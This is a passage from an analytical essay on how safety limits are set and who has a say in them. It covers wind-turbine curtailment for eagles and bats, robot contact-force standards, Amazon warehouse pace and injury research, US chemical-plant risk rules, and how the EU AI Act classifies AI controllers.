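*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) later studied the two sites in Duke's criminal case, Top of the World and Campbell Hill. It compared eagle deaths at Top of the World before and after the cameras were installed. Campbell Hill, about 15 km away, had no curtailment and served as a control for changes that affected the whole area, such as a year with more eagles.

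Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at Campbell Hill. If deaths at Top of the World had also risen by 113%, they would have reached 2.13 times their old level instead of 0.37 times. Compared with that level, the reduction is 1 − 0.37/2.13, or about 83%. The study's unrounded figures give 82%, with a range of 75 to 89%.

In *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, Huso and Dalthorp (2023) objected that the study compared a four-year average with a single year and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. They also saw no evidence that the rise at Campbell Hill would have happened at Top of the World, and questioned why the analysis left out 7 of 42 reported deaths. They estimated a 50% reduction, with a range from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

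The statistical dispute is mostly about the difference between a count and a rate. A site where turbines kill 4.5 eagles a year on average will have some years with two deaths and some with eight, even if nothing about the site changes. The 2021 study could estimate quite precisely how many eagles had died, because searchers found most of the carcasses. But even a perfectly accurate count for one year gives only a rough idea of the long-run rate. One death in a year is compatible with a long-run average of almost zero or of more than five.

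McClure and the other original authors replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that the seven missing eagles didn't meet the study's criteria because they had lain outside the search areas or been found by chance. They pointed out that Huso and Dalthorp had ignored the control site. When they restored the site and their original dividing date to the reanalysis, the evidence again favoured the cameras.

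They had already published the 2022 update, which estimated rates, partly with software that Dalthorp and Huso had helped write. It left out the year of installation, added data from 2020, and compared only the 66 turbines of the same model at each site. Searchers had found these carcasses:

| | Four years before | 16½ months after |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World, with cameras | 18 | 2 |
| Campbell Hill, without cameras | 7 | 4 |

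After correcting for missed carcasses, McClure and colleagues estimated the reduction as

$$1-\frac{\lambda_{T,\text{after}}}{\lambda_{T,\text{before}}\times\dfrac{\lambda_{C,\text{after}}}{\lambda_{C,\text{before}}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of eagles killed per year, $T$ is Top of the World and $C$ is Campbell Hill. The middle estimates were 4.48 before and 1.54 after at Top of the World, and 1.84 and 3.92 at Campbell Hill. Putting them into the formula gives 84%, and the full calculation gave 85%, with a range of 12 to 100%. McClure and colleagues concede that the range in their first study was too narrow.

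Without the control site, the effect is a 66% fall, from 4.48 to 1.54. The rest of the effect comes from an apparent rise at the control site, Campbell Hill, which depends on four carcasses. Campbell Hill was also the less carefully searched site in that period. Searchers went every 56 days instead of every 30 and stopped from August to October 2020, so their chance of finding a given carcass could have been anywhere from 40% to 93%.

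The fall at Top of the World is less likely to be due to chance. At the old rate, searchers would have found about six carcasses on average in 16½ months. They would have found two or fewer only about 5% of the time, or somewhat more often allowing for uncertainty about the old rate. Something else could still have caused the fall, such as a change in the supply of prey or carrion, and McClure and colleagues had no data to test that.

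The cameras probably did save eagles at this site, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they prevented about four deaths in five, give or take a few percentage points. Huso and Dalthorp still think automated curtailment has obvious potential, and both teams want results from more years and more sites. A 2022 evaluation of the Spanish scheme covered 13 years and found that vulture deaths had fallen by more than 90%, with a loss of about half a percent of output. This supports stopping turbines for large soaring birds, but the scheme used human observers, so the evaluation doesn't test the cameras' recognition or the 15-second rule.

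### Hawks, larks and bats

Eagles are a tiny share of the animals that turbines kill. Stevenson and colleagues cite a 2017 federal estimate that turbines on land kill 234,000 birds a year. The 149 other birds in Duke's case included hawks, larks and sparrows. A hawk may benefit from the cameras at Top of the World if the software mistakes it for an eagle, but a lark almost certainly won't. Under the government's current reading of the 1918 law, a company has little legal reason to add hawks or larks to the rules.

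Bats are the more striking omission, because protecting them sacrifices little electricity. By most estimates, turbines in the United States kill several hundred thousand bats a year, mainly on calm nights in late summer and autumn, when a daylight camera can't help. Operators can reduce these deaths by keeping the blades almost still on those nights until the wind reaches a set speed above the one at which the turbine can start generating. Little electricity is lost because the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a 5 m/s wind carries an eighth of the power of a 10 m/s wind.

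Huso helped run an experiment in Pennsylvania in 2008 and 2009 to test whether turbines kill fewer bats when they start at higher wind speeds. Each night, the researchers randomly assigned turbines to start at their usual wind speed, at 5 m/s or at 6.5 m/s. The higher starting speeds cut bat deaths by 44 to 93%, and using them at the whole site for the season would have reduced its yearly output by 1% or less. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence from Wyoming because bats die in much larger numbers than eagles and the researchers could repeat the comparison every night.

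Neither of the bird laws covers bats. The Endangered Species Act protects some, including the Indiana bat, and wind farms within their range may have to slow their turbines at night to get a permit. But the eastern red bat and other species that turbines often kill aren't on the federal list. In 2015 the US industry adopted a voluntary practice of keeping blades nearly still during the autumn migration when the wind is below the speed at which turbines normally start generating power, which loses almost no electricity. Ontario requires wind farms that kill more than ten bats per turbine a year to raise that starting wind speed to 5.5 m/s on late-summer nights. German permits commonly require turbines to stop when bats are active.

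## Warehouse robots and the workers beside them

Robots that work next to people have to slow down or stop before a collision can do harm, under a rule much like the one that stops a turbine for an eagle. International standards limit how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. But warehouse robots can also hurt people without touching them, and the contact limits don't address those injuries. Software sets how fast the robots bring goods to a worker, and someone who lifts items at that pace for a ten-hour shift can injure their back or shoulders.

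### How hard a robot may press

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It describes four ways for robots and people to work together, and only one, "power and force limiting", allows for collisions. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, adopted the specification's power and force limits unchanged. The revision also stopped describing robots themselves as collaborative. A company now has to check each application, because an arm that is gentle on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

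These limits apply mainly to robot arms. The wheeled robots that carry shelves around Amazon's warehouses mostly stay in a fenced area, and driverless trucks have their own standard.

Each part of the body has a limit for force and another for pressure. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that an installation fails if it exceeds either. The pressure limit protects people from edges and corners, and the force limit from a soft, heavy push that could damage deeper tissue or knock someone over. The robot must never touch sensitive areas such as the eyes and larynx.

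For hands and fingers, ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons (N) when the robot clamps the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg. A brief impact may reach twice that, 280 N. To turn the force into a speed, the specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the tissue, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot's moving part and the body part. For a hand, $k$ is 75,000 N/m and $m_H$ is 0.6 kg. If $m_R$ is 6 kg, the robot may hit a free hand at up to 1.4 m/s. A hand that rests against a table can't recoil, so the last term drops out and the limit falls to about 0.4 m/s. The robot's force must then drop to 140 N or less while it holds the hand there.

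This is a hard constraint, and it doesn't depend on the program that plans the robot's movements. The DGUV guide requires separate safety functions to monitor force, speed and position, and forbids engineers to rely on any other limit when they measure a collision. A robot with a learned controller can use the same arrangement. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) recommends fixed limits on speed and force around learned controllers, but its survey found no standard for the ways a multi-fingered robot hand can pinch or crush someone.

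### Whose pain set the limits

The pressure limits for clamping come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which the German accident insurers paid for. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* lists 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a blunt plunger, 14 mm square, against 29 points on the body. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the force rose by 2 to 5 N a second until the volunteer pressed a button at the first pain. The researchers repeated the measurements in three rounds.

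On the pad of the weaker hand's index finger, the median volunteer reported pain at a force of 58 N and a peak pressure of 185 N/cm². A tenth of the volunteers reported pain at 35 N (84 N/cm²) or less, and another tenth only at 102 N (341 N/cm²) or more. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. DGUV warns that the results can't readily be applied to sick people. The sample also provides little information about workers who are pregnant or recovering from an injury.

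ISO then had to choose a point in that spread, much as a company has to choose a tolerable risk before it grades a safety function. It set the clamping-pressure limits at the 75th percentile, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a study by the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg and its partners. So about three-quarters of the volunteers had felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The limit for that fingertip is 270 N/cm². A robot pressing with a plunger like the one at Mainz would reach it at roughly 85 N, well below the 140 N force limit.

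A company that wanted nine in ten of these volunteers to feel no pain there would need a limit of 84 N/cm² and, under the spring model, would have to run the robot at about a third of the speed. The present choice is still cautious about injury, since the Fraunhofer study cites evidence that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load that first causes pain.

The limits for impacts and for blunt clamping have a weaker basis, because ISO estimated them from older literature and called them preliminary. The Fraunhofer team therefore tested 112 people with a pendulum as well as a clamp. They found that results differed between men and women for some parts of the body, and proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. They too excluded anyone with a relevant medical condition, and their doctors ruled out tests on the neck as too dangerous. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model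 Era* still described most of the ISO limits as preliminary in November 2026.

### Fewer severe injuries, more strain

Warehouse work can injure a worker even when no contact limit is exceeded. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, their data covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They counted an injury as severe if the worker missed work, for instance because of a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no absence.

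Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The rise was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites found the job more repetitive but less exhausting, because robots did the long walks and much of the heavy lifting. Some reported targets two to three times as high as at other sites.

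Whether robots make a warehouse safer overall therefore depends on the mix of injuries it started with. Suppose a traditional site has 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year. Under the study's percentages, these would become 2.4 and 7.1, so the total would rise from 8 to 9.5 even though fewer people would miss work. If the site had started with 6 severe and 2 non-severe injuries, the total would fall.

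Differences in how injuries are measured probably explain some of the disagreement with earlier work. Engadget reports that the news organisation Reveal found serious injuries to be 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Reveal's "serious" injuries included those that led only to restricted duties, which Burtch and his co-authors count as non-severe. Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites in 2022, both for injuries that caused absence and for all recordable injuries (those that need more than basic first aid).

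None of these comparisons assigned robots to warehouses at random. Amazon uses robots mainly where it stores smaller items, and lighter goods could themselves prevent some severe injuries. The increase during busy periods is better evidence about pace because the goods and the building stay much the same, but it isn't conclusive, since Amazon also hires inexperienced staff for the holidays.

### What the software optimises

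In a robotic warehouse, wheeled robots bring tall storage units called pods to workers at fixed stations. "Pickers" take out the items customers ordered, and "stowers" put new stock in. Fleet software controls which pod goes to which station and when. It is generally designed to keep the stations supplied and the robots' journeys short. Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its robots, would cut their travel time by 10%.

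Shorter journeys save electricity, but they can also bring the next pod sooner. Workers at traditional warehouses were expected to handle about 100 items an hour, and those at robotic ones up to 400, according to Reveal's reporting in Carrier Management (2020). In 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent Amazon a warning letter about physical strain at a robotic site in New Jersey.

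The software does take some account of workers' bodies. Amazon says its algorithms direct people to pick and stow between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by 5% on average and on the shoulder by 7%. This benefits workers if the pace stays the same, but if the force adds up with each item, a 10% faster pace would more than cancel the reduction. Amazon doesn't explain how the software weighs strain against speed.

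Other software pressures workers directly. Amazon records how many items each person handles and automatically sends disciplinary warnings to some of the slowest 5%. In October 2020, it warned only those in that group who also averaged less than half their expected rate.

### Project Soteria

Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's research on the pace of work comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). The staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the company. They interviewed 135 workers, who were not a random sample, so the report's quotations from Amazon's internal papers are more valuable than the interviews. However, the committee received only 285 documents from Amazon and never saw the data behind the quoted papers.

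Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen by 40% at the start of the pandemic. The team analysed 42 possible factors over 28 weeks, using records of about 423,000 employees. It concluded that injuries had fallen partly because Amazon stopped sending speed warnings in March 2020. At some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning. The team also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15% less likely.

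The team asked Amazon to keep the pause on warnings while it studied the question, and to test more generous time off. Managers refused both requests. They wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity", and the team's next analysis looked for ways to

$$\text{maximise the work rate}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{injury likelihood}\le\text{threshold}$$

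This is a constrained decision problem that maximizes pace subject to a limit on injuries, so how well it protects workers depends on where that limit is set. The team looked for the fastest pace that would keep injuries constant at Amazon, where the injury rate was already above the industry average. They calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only with full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more warnings. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

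In a 2021 trial at a warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, and strain injuries fell by half. The average picking rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but ended the trial higher than it started. This was only one small trial, but it suggests that safety and output don't always conflict. Amazon says it has introduced some job rotation, but the committee couldn't establish whether this was a result of the trial.

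The team's other idea was "pod gapping", a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before the next pod arrives, which would require only one new rule in the fleet software. If a picker handles 300 items an hour and takes three from each pod, a pause before every pod would lower the pace to between 212 and 235 items an hour.

Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to review the proposal. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury because of their "frailty". It recommended against testing pod gapping, and Amazon dropped the idea.

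An obvious alternative explanation for Core AI's finding, which the team acknowledges in its report, is that people slow down when they are hurt. One worker told the committee that he had gone from 212 items an hour to 55 after he injured his shoulder. The team couldn't follow individuals over time, and it had data on how fast people worked but not on how fast Amazon expected them to work. Soteria's evidence is also limited, because the pandemic changed demand, staffing and much else in the same weeks as the warnings stopped. People with plenty of time off may rest a sore back at home without reporting it, which would lower reported injuries more than actual ones.

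### A ceiling of 1,940 picks

Around 2021, another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, studied strain on pickers' lower backs and set an upper limit of 1,940 items per ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker handled 2,398, and at some sites people exceeded 3,000. The limit could have served as a hard constraint. The team proposed that when someone was on course to exceed it, the software at their station should stop assigning work and display an instruction to rest.

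The size of the benefit is less clear than the committee suggests. The Elderwand team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strain injuries by 19.1%. The limit also cuts the number of items by 19.1%, from 2,398 to 1,940, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in exact proportion to the number of items. But the team also reported that each extra 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would reduce the risk by only 3 to 4%.

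Amazon never adopted the limit. The company says that it tried the required breaks on a small scale and that they didn't work. Its witness in a legal case said they failed because the software could not hold workers to the limit. The trial therefore shows that the tool failed, but not whether fewer picks would have reduced injuries. According to Elderwand's paper, the trial would be too small to measure injuries and would be judged by how much it disrupted operations.

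### Amazon's reply

Amazon calls Soteria flawed and the committee's account selective. It mainly argues that deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% and injuries that caused absence from work fell by 75%. The company says deliveries became faster because products were closer to customers, and that its targets reflect what most people at a site already achieve.

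The declines are large, but delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast a picker works. A parcel that arrives a day sooner because the warehouse is closer doesn't change the strain on a picker's back. The two percentages also don't show what happened to less severe injuries. If more than about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019 caused absence, the rate of the remaining injuries must have risen, which is the same pattern Burtch and his co-authors found.

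The outcome of a case in Washington state supports Amazon more strongly. The state's labour department had cited the company for ergonomic hazards, and in 2024, after six weeks of testimony, a judge threw out the citations. By Amazon's account, the judge ruled that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and an appeal upheld the decision. Although the ruling doesn't show that the pace was safe, the judge found the department's case unproven even after hearing about Soteria.

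### Laws on work quotas

US regulators have trouble acting on the pace of work because they have no federal rule to enforce. OSHA issued a standard on repetitive strain in 2000, and Congress repealed it the following year. Since then the agency has had to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, so it must argue each case from the beginning. In December 2024 it settled its ergonomics cases at ten Amazon warehouses. Amazon paid $145,000 and agreed to take ergonomic measures across the company.

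Some states regulate quotas instead. In December 2024 the Senate committee counted four states that require warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and what happens if they miss them. California's law, in force since 2022, also bans quotas that stop people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas.

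These rules, like the EU AI Act's provisions on informing workers, mostly help people find out what the system requires of them. They don't limit how much it can require. An employer that openly requires 350 picks an hour and leaves time for breaks may well comply. A New York law addresses injuries more directly. Since June 2025, it has required large warehouse employers to run programmes to prevent muscle and joint injuries. A federal bill would have combined rules on quotas with a new OSHA standard on strain, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

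### Why contact has a limit and pace has a target

Collisions are easier to measure and trace to a cause than strain. A single machine causes a collision at one moment, and an engineer can measure the force with a gauge, whereas strain builds up over months and has several possible causes, including the worker's life outside the warehouse. A contact limit also slows a robot only where it might hit someone, while a limit on picks directly reduces the warehouse's output, so it is no surprise that Amazon treats pace as a target.

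Scientific uncertainty is a weaker explanation, because ISO put preliminary impact limits into its specification before anyone had tested them properly and left researchers to improve them later. Amazon had a provisional figure for picks, based on research into the job itself, and chose not to apply it.

A randomised trial could show whether a pace limit works, as the Pennsylvania experiment did for bats. Amazon could introduce gaps between pods at randomly chosen warehouses and keep the usual pace at others. The researchers would have to follow each worker for months, including those who quit or change jobs, because they might otherwise miss people who left after being injured. They would also need to include injuries that lead only to lighter duties, and ask workers about pain as well as counting reports. Amazon would have to reduce expected rates and warnings along with the flow of pods,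 or workers might rush to make up for the pauses.

The trial would also have to be large. If 4 in 100 pickers suffer a strain injury each year, researchers would need to follow about 9,800 pickers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction. The actual number would be higher because workers at the same site share the same conditions. This is feasible, since Amazon has over 740,000 warehouse workers in the United States. If the true reduction is only 4%, each group would need about 240,000 pickers.

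## Who must be consulted: US chemical-plant rules and the EU AI Act

Amazon's managers could turn down a limit on picks because the decision was theirs alone. Employers at US chemical plants, however, have had to consult their workers since 1992 when they analyse what could go wrong. They don't have to consult the neighbours, who can only see some information about the plant. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than sites. It requires employers to tell workers about some of these systems, and it probably leaves many energy-saving controllers outside its strictest rules.

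### Two US rules for one plant

In 1990 Congress told two agencies to write rules on chemical accidents. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect employees. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which protects people and nature outside the site. Each rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. For butadiene, the gas that the AI controller at Yokkaichi helps to purify, the threshold is 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) under both rules, so a similar plant in Texas would probably have to follow both. Neither rule would normally apply to a wind farm or an ordinary data centre.

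The two rules overlap heavily. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the second rule, explains that the agency copied most of OSHA's prevention duties so that a company could run a single programme for workers, the public and the environment. One hazard analysis can therefore satisfy both agencies. However, OSHA requires the analysis to cover the effects of failed controls "on employees in the workplace", while EPA's version omits that phrase, so it covers effects on anyone.

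EPA also makes each company calculate how far a worst-case release could spread. If no school, hospital or other public place is within reach, and no accident in the past five years had consequences off the site, the process falls under Program 1, which has minimal requirements. Most other processes fall under Program 2 or the stricter Program 3. Having neighbours can therefore add to a plant's duties, but it doesn't give those neighbours a say in how the company carries them out.

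### Who takes part in the hazard analysis

According to the Teamsters union's summary, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, OSHA's rule calls for a team with expertise in engineering and in running the process. At least one member must be an employee who has experience with the process, and one must know the method of analysis. The rule doesn't require a doctor, an environmental specialist or a local resident. The teams that grade safety functions have much the same membership.

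Other employees have rights too. According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, employers must consult employees and their representatives "on the conduct and development of process hazards analyses". Employers must also let them read the finished analyses and everything else the rule requires the company to write down. They have a right to be informed and to comment, but the employer doesn't need anyone's agreement.

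Suppose the Texas plant wants an AI controller to move the valves on its butadiene column. Under OSHA's rule, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company already has a written list of safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Engineers would normally copy the relevant ones into the constraint set.
2. Before the controller starts, the company reviews how the change affects safety and health, and revises its operating procedures.
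3. It informs and trains the staff whose work will change.
4. The hazard-analysis team considers the controller no later than the next update, which is due every five years.

Employees can read the limits in the first step and have a right to be heard in the fourth. It is less clear whether they may see the reward function, because the right of access covers only information that the rule requires. They would be able to see a limit that protects the pressure vessel, but might not be able to see the weight that sets how hard the controller pushes towards it.

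### What neighbours may see

People outside the plant fence have had access to less information, and getting it has taken more effort. Federal reading rooms hold paper copies of the worst-case calculations. A visitor can request the calculations for up to 10 sites a year anywhere in the country, plus any site whose release could reach the district where the visitor lives or works. EPA concedes that there are few reading rooms, even in large states, and that they are generally far from the communities at risk.

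Local emergency planning committees offer a more practical route. They are supposed to include community groups, so a neighbour can have a seat on one. The committees plan how to respond to chemical accidents and give residents information about local chemicals, but they don't set a plant's operating limits. In a 2023 survey, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236 were inactive or of unknown status.

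EPA opened a third route on 1 March 2024, when it put most of its data on covered plants online in a Public Data Tool. In April 2025, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters complained that the agency had recently taken the tool down (*Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool*, 2025). Eighteen Republican state attorneys general asked EPA in May 2026 to remove it (Borst, *Red AGs warn Zeldin of chemical facility security risks*, 2026), so it seems to have been back online by then.

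All three routes give residents more information about a plant's dangers than about its safety limits. Residents can learn which chemicals the plant holds and what accidents it has reported, but generally not the pressure at which the column shuts down, how many people the company counted in the danger area, or which recommendations managers turned down.

### The 2024 amendments and the plan to undo them

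Some of that was due to change under EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), amendments that the Biden administration issued that March. They gave workers a larger role in prevention and people within 6 miles (10 km) of a plant a right to ask the company for information. EPA chose that distance because 90% of the worst-case toxic releases that companies had calculated would stay within it. In February 2026, the Trump administration proposed removing or narrowing most of the additions.

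| Added in 2024 | Mainly for | Proposal of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting employees about what to do with the findings of hazard analyses, audits and accident investigations | Workers | Remove |
| Written authority for staff to recommend or carry out a shutdown | Workers | Remove |
| A channel for reporting hazards, anonymously if wished | Workers | Remove |
| Participation plan and access to hazard reviews at Program 2 sites | Workers | Keep, without the training |
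| Chemical hazard information from the company on request, in several languages | Neighbours | Replace with EPA's online tool |
| Explanations for declining to close gaps between old and current safety codes | Neighbours and workers | Remove |
| Study of safer technologies at refineries and chemical plants | Both | Keep only a first study, for new processes in any industry |
| Outside audit after one reportable accident | Both | Remove, or require only after two accidents in five years |

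The first row matters most for the limits. A hazard-analysis team can recommend a lower pressure limit, but managers decide whether to adopt it, and the 2024 amendment required them to consult employees when making that decision. EPA now argues that this duty is redundant because the team already includes someone who knows the process, so its recommendations should reflect what employees know. That argument is fair about how recommendations are made but less convincing about the managers' decision, since having an employee on the team doesn't ensure that anyone asks the workforce before managers reject a recommendation. EPA expects companies to involve knowledgeable staff in that decision anyway.

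The agency has a better case on shutdowns. Existing rules require companies to write emergency procedures and name a qualified person to carry them out, and the 2024 amendment wasn't meant to create new powers. A written reminder can still be useful, since some control-room operators at Yokkaichi seem to have been unsure whether they were allowed to stop the AI.

Companies have never had to follow most of the additions. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that the amendments took effect in 2024 but most compliance dates were more than two years away. The duties on employee participation and public information were due to start on 10 May 2027. The law firm Spencer Fane's note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (August 2026) reports that the agency had received about 31,000 comments and expected a final rule late in the year. The note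 advises companies to keep following the existing rule until then.

This would be the fourth change in under ten years. EPA added similar duties to inform the public and hire outside auditors in 2017, withdrew most of them in 2019, and brought them back in a different form in 2024.

### What industry says about cost and security

Companies object that the 2024 duties are expensive, duplicate other laws and haven't been shown to prevent accidents. EPA estimates that its proposal would save them $235 to 240 million a year. Most of this, $168.7 million, would come from no longer making some plants adopt safer technology, which has little to do with participation. Dropping the additions on employee participation would save $11.0 million, and dropping those on public information would save $12.7 million. Together, these two savings average about $2,000 a year for each of the roughly 12,000 sites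 the rule covers.

Backup power for the monitors at a plant's perimeter, a smaller item in the same estimate, would have cost all the companies together about $0.3 million a year. These monitors can show what is reaching the neighbours, and a power cut is a likely time for something to go wrong.

The security objection is that a list of chemicals, quantities and procedures would help someone plan an attack. A US Department of Justice assessment in 2000 found that even public facts become more useful to criminals once someone assembles them in one place. When EPA announced it would reconsider the 2024 rule, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the rule made chemical plants "more vulnerable to attack".

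EPA is more cautious in the proposal itself, where it says it knows of no new data linking public access to more crime or deliberate releases. It cites a database of 84 deliberate acts against chemical and petrochemical sites, which includes no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. This is weaker evidence that public access is safe than it may seem, because the information was hard to get for most of those years. Chemical accidents, however, are common. In *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the rollback, counts more than 2,800 reported incidents at covered sites since 2004, in which 113 people died and about 764,000 had to evacuate or stay indoors.

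EPA's compromise is to keep the online tool but remove its map and allow searches only by county or site name. That might slow down an attacker a little, but it would also make it harder for a parent who doesn't know any company's name to find out what is near a school. The tool would show the chemicals, their safety data sheets, past accidents, emergency contacts and planned exercises, but not how the company chose its limits.

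Secrecy is easier to justify for the location of a valve that would release a toxic cloud than for a limit on flaring at night or the number of residents the company assumed would be at home. The valve's location is much more useful to a saboteur.

### Whether taking part changes the limits

No study seems to compare the limits that hazard-analysis teams choose with and without wider participation. EPA says it knows of no information showing that the added duty to consult employees has had a demonstrable effect on safety, and asks for any that exists. There was little evidence to find because the duty hadn't started. The agency also says the data on older state and county programmes in New Jersey and California are too limited to judge whether their reviews of safer technology work.

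The nearest evidence on workers concerns injuries. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing workplaces. Workplaces with joint safety committees whose worker members all came from unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management decided alone. The study adjusted for other differences between workplaces, but firms that welcome a committee may also be more careful in ways the survey missed. A committee can also reduce injuries through better training or repairs, without changing any safety limits.

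The best evidence on neighbours comes from the Chinese experiment in which citizens complained about companies that had broken pollution limits. Public complaints to regulators on social media reduced violations more than private ones did. The researchers assigned the complaints at random, so the effect was very probably real. The experiment shows that outsiders can get a limit enforced after somebody else has set it.

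EPA also cites reviews that found people who receive information before an emergency know more about what to do and are readier to do it. An earlier EPA analysis relied on studies in which information about local chemicals made nearby property markets more efficient, meaning that house prices adjusted to the danger. This helps buyers, but sellers bear the loss and the plant is as dangerous as before.

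The AI cases suggest that who is consulted affects which safety constraints are written, since BCOOLER's constraints came partly from talks with facility managers. We don't know what constraints tenants would have added.

Researchers could settle part of this by having pairs of hazard teams analyze the same plant, with a trained resident added to one team in each pair, and comparing the limits the teams recommend and the number of people they estimate are in the danger area. They would need many pairs, because two teams of engineers often disagree about the same plant even when neither includes a resident.

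### When a controller is a "safety component"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems, and most of its duties concern those it classes as high-risk. The provider, the firm that develops the system, has to manage its risks and document its design. The deployer, which here is usually the operating company, has to supervise its use. High-risk systems include safety components in critical infrastructure, which means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

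The 2024 text defines a safety component as a part that "fulfils a safety function" or one whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". An introductory passage in the Act, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, narrows this for infrastructure to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

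An AI controller that saves energy in a data centre's cooling system does not fit that description well, because its purpose is to cut the electricity bill and the data centre needs cooling to function. The controller could still meet the second half of the definition if a bad setting would overheat the servers. But if separate equipment restores conventional cooling before any damage occurs, the company can argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody. Good backup systems may therefore keep a controller out of the high-risk class, which is reasonable as far as accidents go.

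But the definition misses harm from a controller that works as intended, such as louder fan noise at night, because its second half covers only failures and malfunctions.

If companies used the systems from the earlier cases in the EU, they would probably fall into these classes:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling controller | Probably not, if a reliable backup exists | The sector is on the list, but the controller's job is to save energy |
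| Boiler advice at a power station | Probably not, for similar reasons | Electricity supply is on the list |
| Distillation-column controller | Not as critical infrastructure | Chemical production isn't on the list |
| Aeration controller for sewage | Probably not | The list covers the supply of water |
| Camera that stops turbines for eagles | Probably not | It protects neither people nor property |
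| Warehouse software that rates workers, or assigns tasks by their behaviour | Yes | The Act lists such uses under employment |

A controller can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU product law requires an outside body to check. This might cover an AI system in a boiler's protective equipment, but it probably wouldn't cover one that reduces the boiler's fuel use.

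### Impact assessments and notices to workers

Article 27 is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring an assessment of whom a controller might hurt. It requires some deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. They must identify the groups of people likely to be affected, the harms those people could suffer, and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

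Article 27 exempts high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment. A city heating company with an AI safety component wouldn't have to make one, though a city that used AI to decide who receives benefits would. These systems are also missing from the Act's public database, because companies register them with national authorities instead, and the right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision doesn't cover them. Security is a plausible reason for keeping the register closed, but a weaker one for not requiring the assessment, since a company could show it only to the authorities.

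Removing the exemption wouldn't by itself require deployers to consult neighbours. Where the duty applies, the Act only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the affected groups.

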